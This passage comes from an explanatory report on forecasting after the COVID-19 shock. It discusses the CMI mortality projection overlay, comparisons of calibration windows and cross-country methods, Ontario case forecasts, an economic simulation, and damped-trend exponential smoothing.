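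| Year | Mortality | Overlay, one-year half-life | Underlying mortality | Overlay, nine-month half-life | Underlying mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 110 | 12% | 98.2 | 12% | 98.2 |
| 2021 | 104 | 6% | 98.1 | 4.8% | 99.3 |
| 2022 | 101 | 3% | 98.1 | 1.9% | 99.1 |
| 2023 | 100 | 1.5% | 98.5 | 0.8% | 99.3 |
| 2024 | 96 | 0.8% | 95.3 | 0.3% | 95.7 |
| 2025 | 94 | 0.4% | 93.6 | 0.1% | 93.9 |

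With the shorter half-life, less of the mortality from 2021 to 2024 counts as an effect of the pandemic and more as a result of lasting conditions. Barnett Waddingham estimated that this changes life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5%. The two versions are already close by 2025, so the choice of half-life should matter less as data accumulate.

The overlay works like a dummy variable whose effect fades over time. It describes the pandemic better than a one-off outlier would, and it lets the model use data from 2022 onwards without treating those years as normal. But it assumes that the pandemic's effect fades to zero at the same rate for everyone.

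### What later deaths showed

The pandemic's effect on mortality mostly passed for the population as a whole. CMI (2026) reported in March that mortality had fallen every year since 2020 and reached a record low in 2025. By the end of June, mortality for 2026 was 2.4% below the year before, according to CMI's *England & Wales mortality monitor* (2026). CMI (2026) reported in July that deaths involving COVID-19 had fallen from 11,700 in the first half of 2023 to about 800 in the first half of 2026.

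A simple long-run projection would have predicted 2025 mortality well. Mortality in 2020 was 14% above 2019 and about 10% above the 2015–2019 average, so 2019 must have been about 3.5% below that average. Before the pandemic, mortality was falling by around 0.5% a year. A projection that continued this decline from 2019 would have put 2025 mortality about 6% below the 2015–2019 average, which matches the actual level.

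Ignoring 2020 and 2021 was therefore a good decision for projecting overall mortality, but the half-year cut in the 2022 edition looks too large for pensioners. The next increases reversed about five months of the cut for men but only about two months for women. The rise in the 2024 edition came partly from the new method and partly from lower mortality.

In 2025, mortality was 7% below the 2015–2019 average at ages 60 to 79 but 2% above it at ages 20 to 59. The 2024 edition added terms that let trends differ by age, which earlier editions could hardly represent. In a discussion recorded in Daneel, Bale and colleagues (2026), *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages*, Andrew Hunt of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re attributed the higher mortality at ages 45 to 65 to heart disease and cirrhosis of the liver, and expected it to fade only gradually. Hunt also thought an overlay of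 the same size at every age might not suit younger people. A shock can evidently persist in one part of a population after it has faded in another, and figures for the whole population don't show this difference.

The pandemic can still distort projections in the opposite direction. From the pandemic peak in 2020 to 2025, mortality fell by about 3% a year on these rounded figures, a rate that would almost halve it if continued for 20 years. From 2019 to 2025 it fell by only about 0.4% a year, which would reduce it by 8% over 20 years. The CMI warns that its latest five-year averages of mortality improvement are unusually high because they start from the peak.

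Even without a pandemic, one more year of data can noticeably change these projections. Daneel and colleagues estimated how mortality in 2026 would affect the next edition, due in March 2027. If mortality falls by 2%, projected life expectancy for a 65-year-old man would rise by about 1%, or roughly 12 weeks. The rise would be 0.2% if mortality doesn't fall and 2.3% if it falls by 5%.

### Longer records and other countries

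A longer record can help even when forecasting one year ahead. In *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality*, Leger, Rizzi and Basellini (2025) forecast monthly death rates in 25 European countries before the pandemic, using either the last five or the last ten years of data. Researchers need such forecasts to estimate excess deaths, the difference between actual deaths and the number expected without a shock, and they usually use five years of data.

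The models combined a trend with a seasonal wave that peaks in winter. The table compares a straight trend with one that can bend. The errors are averages across the countries, as a percentage of the death rate.

| Trend | Error with 5 years | Error with 10 years | Countries where 10 years did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.8% | 4.6% | 18 of 25 |
| Flexible curve | 4.9% | 4.5% | 23 of 25 |

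The best window depends on the model. In 18 countries, a straight line was the most accurate of the three models Leger and colleagues tried with five years of data. With ten years, the flexible curve shown here was the most accurate in 13 countries. This may be because a straight line over ten years misses changes in the trend, whereas a flexible curve needs the extra data to separate a real bend from noise. The gains were modest. Leger and colleagues recommend their flexible models for only one to three years ahead because the forecast ranges widen quickly.

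One country's record may be too short to forecast mortality decades ahead, so Clark also uses records from other countries. The method summarises death rates by age and sex in five numbers for each country and year in a large international database. These numbers move together so closely that most countries appear to follow nearly the same path from high to low mortality. To forecast, Clark places a country on this path according to its current mortality and moves it forward at the speed typical of countries at that level, giving more weight to recent decades.

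In the forecast, the difference between the country's own age pattern and the common one shrinks over time. Clark estimated half-lives of 12 to 32 years from past data, so 31% to 65% of a difference would remain after 20 years. The forecast therefore starts from the country's own data and relies more on the shared path as the horizon grows.

Clark tested the method by forecasting life expectancy up to 50 years ahead. For each country's forecasts, Clark left that country out of the data for the shared path. A negative bias in the table means that the forecasts were too low on average.

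| Method | Average absolute error, years | Bias, years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared path | 4.10 | +1.1 |
| Lee-Carter | 3.82 | −3.2 |
| Hyndman-Ullah, an extension of Lee-Carter | 4.09 | −3.5 |
| Clark's version of the United Nations method | – | +3.3 |

Borrowing from other countries removed most of the bias but didn't make the typical forecast more accurate. Lee-Carter had the smallest average error, though most of that error was in one direction. An insurer with business in many countries might prefer the shared path, since that path's errors are more likely to cancel out across countries, but a pension fund in a single country has less reason to.

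The ranking also changed with the horizon. Clark's version of the United Nations method, which bases the pace of improvement on current life expectancy, was the most accurate at short horizons. At longer horizons, its forecasts became increasingly optimistic, while those from Lee-Carter and its extension became increasingly pessimistic.

### Weeks ahead in Ontario

The best method can also change with the horizon when forecasts extend only a few weeks ahead. In *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2025), Zou, Li and colleagues forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in Ontario one to six weeks ahead. They compared ARIMA with random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, on 190 weeks of data from January 2020 to October 2023.

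After cases peaked or bottomed out, ARIMA adapted quickly after a few new observations, while the tree methods changed more gradually. But ARIMA's errors grew faster as the forecast horizon lengthened. This is consistent with how a fitted line extrapolates, since a model that quickly picks up a new direction also projects it further ahead.

Zou and colleagues then took a weighted average of the three methods, using the weights that had minimised the squared percentage errors of past forecasts at each horizon. This average had the lowest error at every horizon they plotted.

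For a forecast two weeks ahead at the end of the record, ARIMA and XGBoost were both more accurate when trained only on data from March 2022 onwards than when trained on earlier data as well. Testing, vaccination and the virus itself had changed, so the older data described a different process. But this comparison uses only one forecast of one series. Zou and colleagues also chose the turning points in hindsight and reported their results only in charts, so the study is stronger evidence that the forecast horizon matters than that 20 months is the right training window.

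### Five-year windows in an economic model

A short calibration window doesn't ensure a quick response. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) simulated the US economy with a model in which households learned their behaviour from survey data. They made forecasts from each year's observed conditions and, from 2020 onwards, recalibrated the model on the preceding five years.

The model missed the 2020 downturn, and its forecasts then lagged behind the turning point. Mi and colleagues link the lag to the starting state, because they first used 2020 conditions to forecast 2021. With annual data, even a one-year window would have been too late. By 2024, one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital were within 0.8% of the actual values.

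Another version started in 2014, with parameters fitted to 2015–2019 and no later updates. It also missed the downturn, but its typical error for the level of output between 2020 and 2024 was only about 2.5%. Output had returned close to its old path, so the outdated trend was still useful. The typical error for consumption was about 7%.

Mi and colleagues imposed the shock on their model by cutting working hours to 92% of their planned level in 2020 and then restoring them. The model produced a 5.2% rebound in output in 2021, compared with an actual rebound of 6.1%. As with lockdown dates in the electricity forecasts, knowing the shock's cause and duration helped more than refitting could have, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had to guess both.

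### A fast level and a slow trend

Since an unusual year is better evidence about the level of a series than about its slope, forecasters can let the two adapt at different speeds. Exponential smoothing with a trend does this with separate smoothing rates, a for the level and c for the trend:

new level = a × latest value + (1−a) × (old level + old trend)

new trend = c × (new level − old level) + (1−c) × old trend

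The forecast h years ahead is the new level plus h times the new trend. A shock of s in the latest year moves the level by as and the trend by cas, so the forecast moves by

as(1 + ch)

A damped trend limits the second part. It multiplies the projected yearly change by φ, a number below 1, at each step, so the sum φ + φ² + … + φʰ replaces h. For a 20-year horizon with φ = 0.9, this sum is 7.9 instead of 20. The table shows how much of the shock enters the forecast, as a multiple of s.

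| Level rate a | Trend rate c | Damping φ | 1 year ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | None | 1.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | None | 0.84 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | None | 0.21 | 0.40 |

With a fast level and a slow, damped trend, the forecast moves by nearly the full size of the shock at both horizons. This is about right for a lasting shift and too much for a passing shock, but the error no longer grows much with the horizon. The forecaster still has to choose *a* based on whether they expect the change to last.

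Updating the trend slowly is also risky, because an outdated trend can persist for years. With c = 0.05, about 60% of it remains after ten years, even if the level follows the data exactly. In England and Wales, mortality fell by more than 2% a year for most of 2002 to 2011, then by around 0.5% a year. A forecast that continued the 2% decline from 2011 would have put 2019 mortality about 12% too low. Partly because of this slowdown, the CMI's projected life expectancy at 65 was about 21 months lower in the 2023 edition than in the 2009 edition, its first, according to Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows small drop in cohort life expectancy*.

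Damping also fails when a trend continues. If a series keeps falling by 1 a year, it falls by 20 over 20 years, but the damped forecast with φ = 0.9 falls by only 7.9. The CMI's model avoids this by blending the recent trend into an assumed long-term rate instead of zero. If the initial rate is wrong by one percentage point and the error fades in a straight line over 20 years, the accumulated error is about 10%, compared with 20% if the error didn't fade. But the result depends heavily on the long-term rate, which comes from judgement.

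The evidence for these hybrids is better at short horizons. Damped trends have done well in the M forecasting competitions, where the longest horizons were six years for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. Doornik, Castle and Hendry damped the trends in their COVID-19 forecasts, but didn't isolate how much this contributed to their results. For mortality, Clark's test supports combining a country's own starting point with a slower shared path to reduce bias, but not to reduce average error. The CMI uses a blend of this kind but its use doesn't test the idea, and nobody can fully score a 20-year projection starting in 2020 before 2040.
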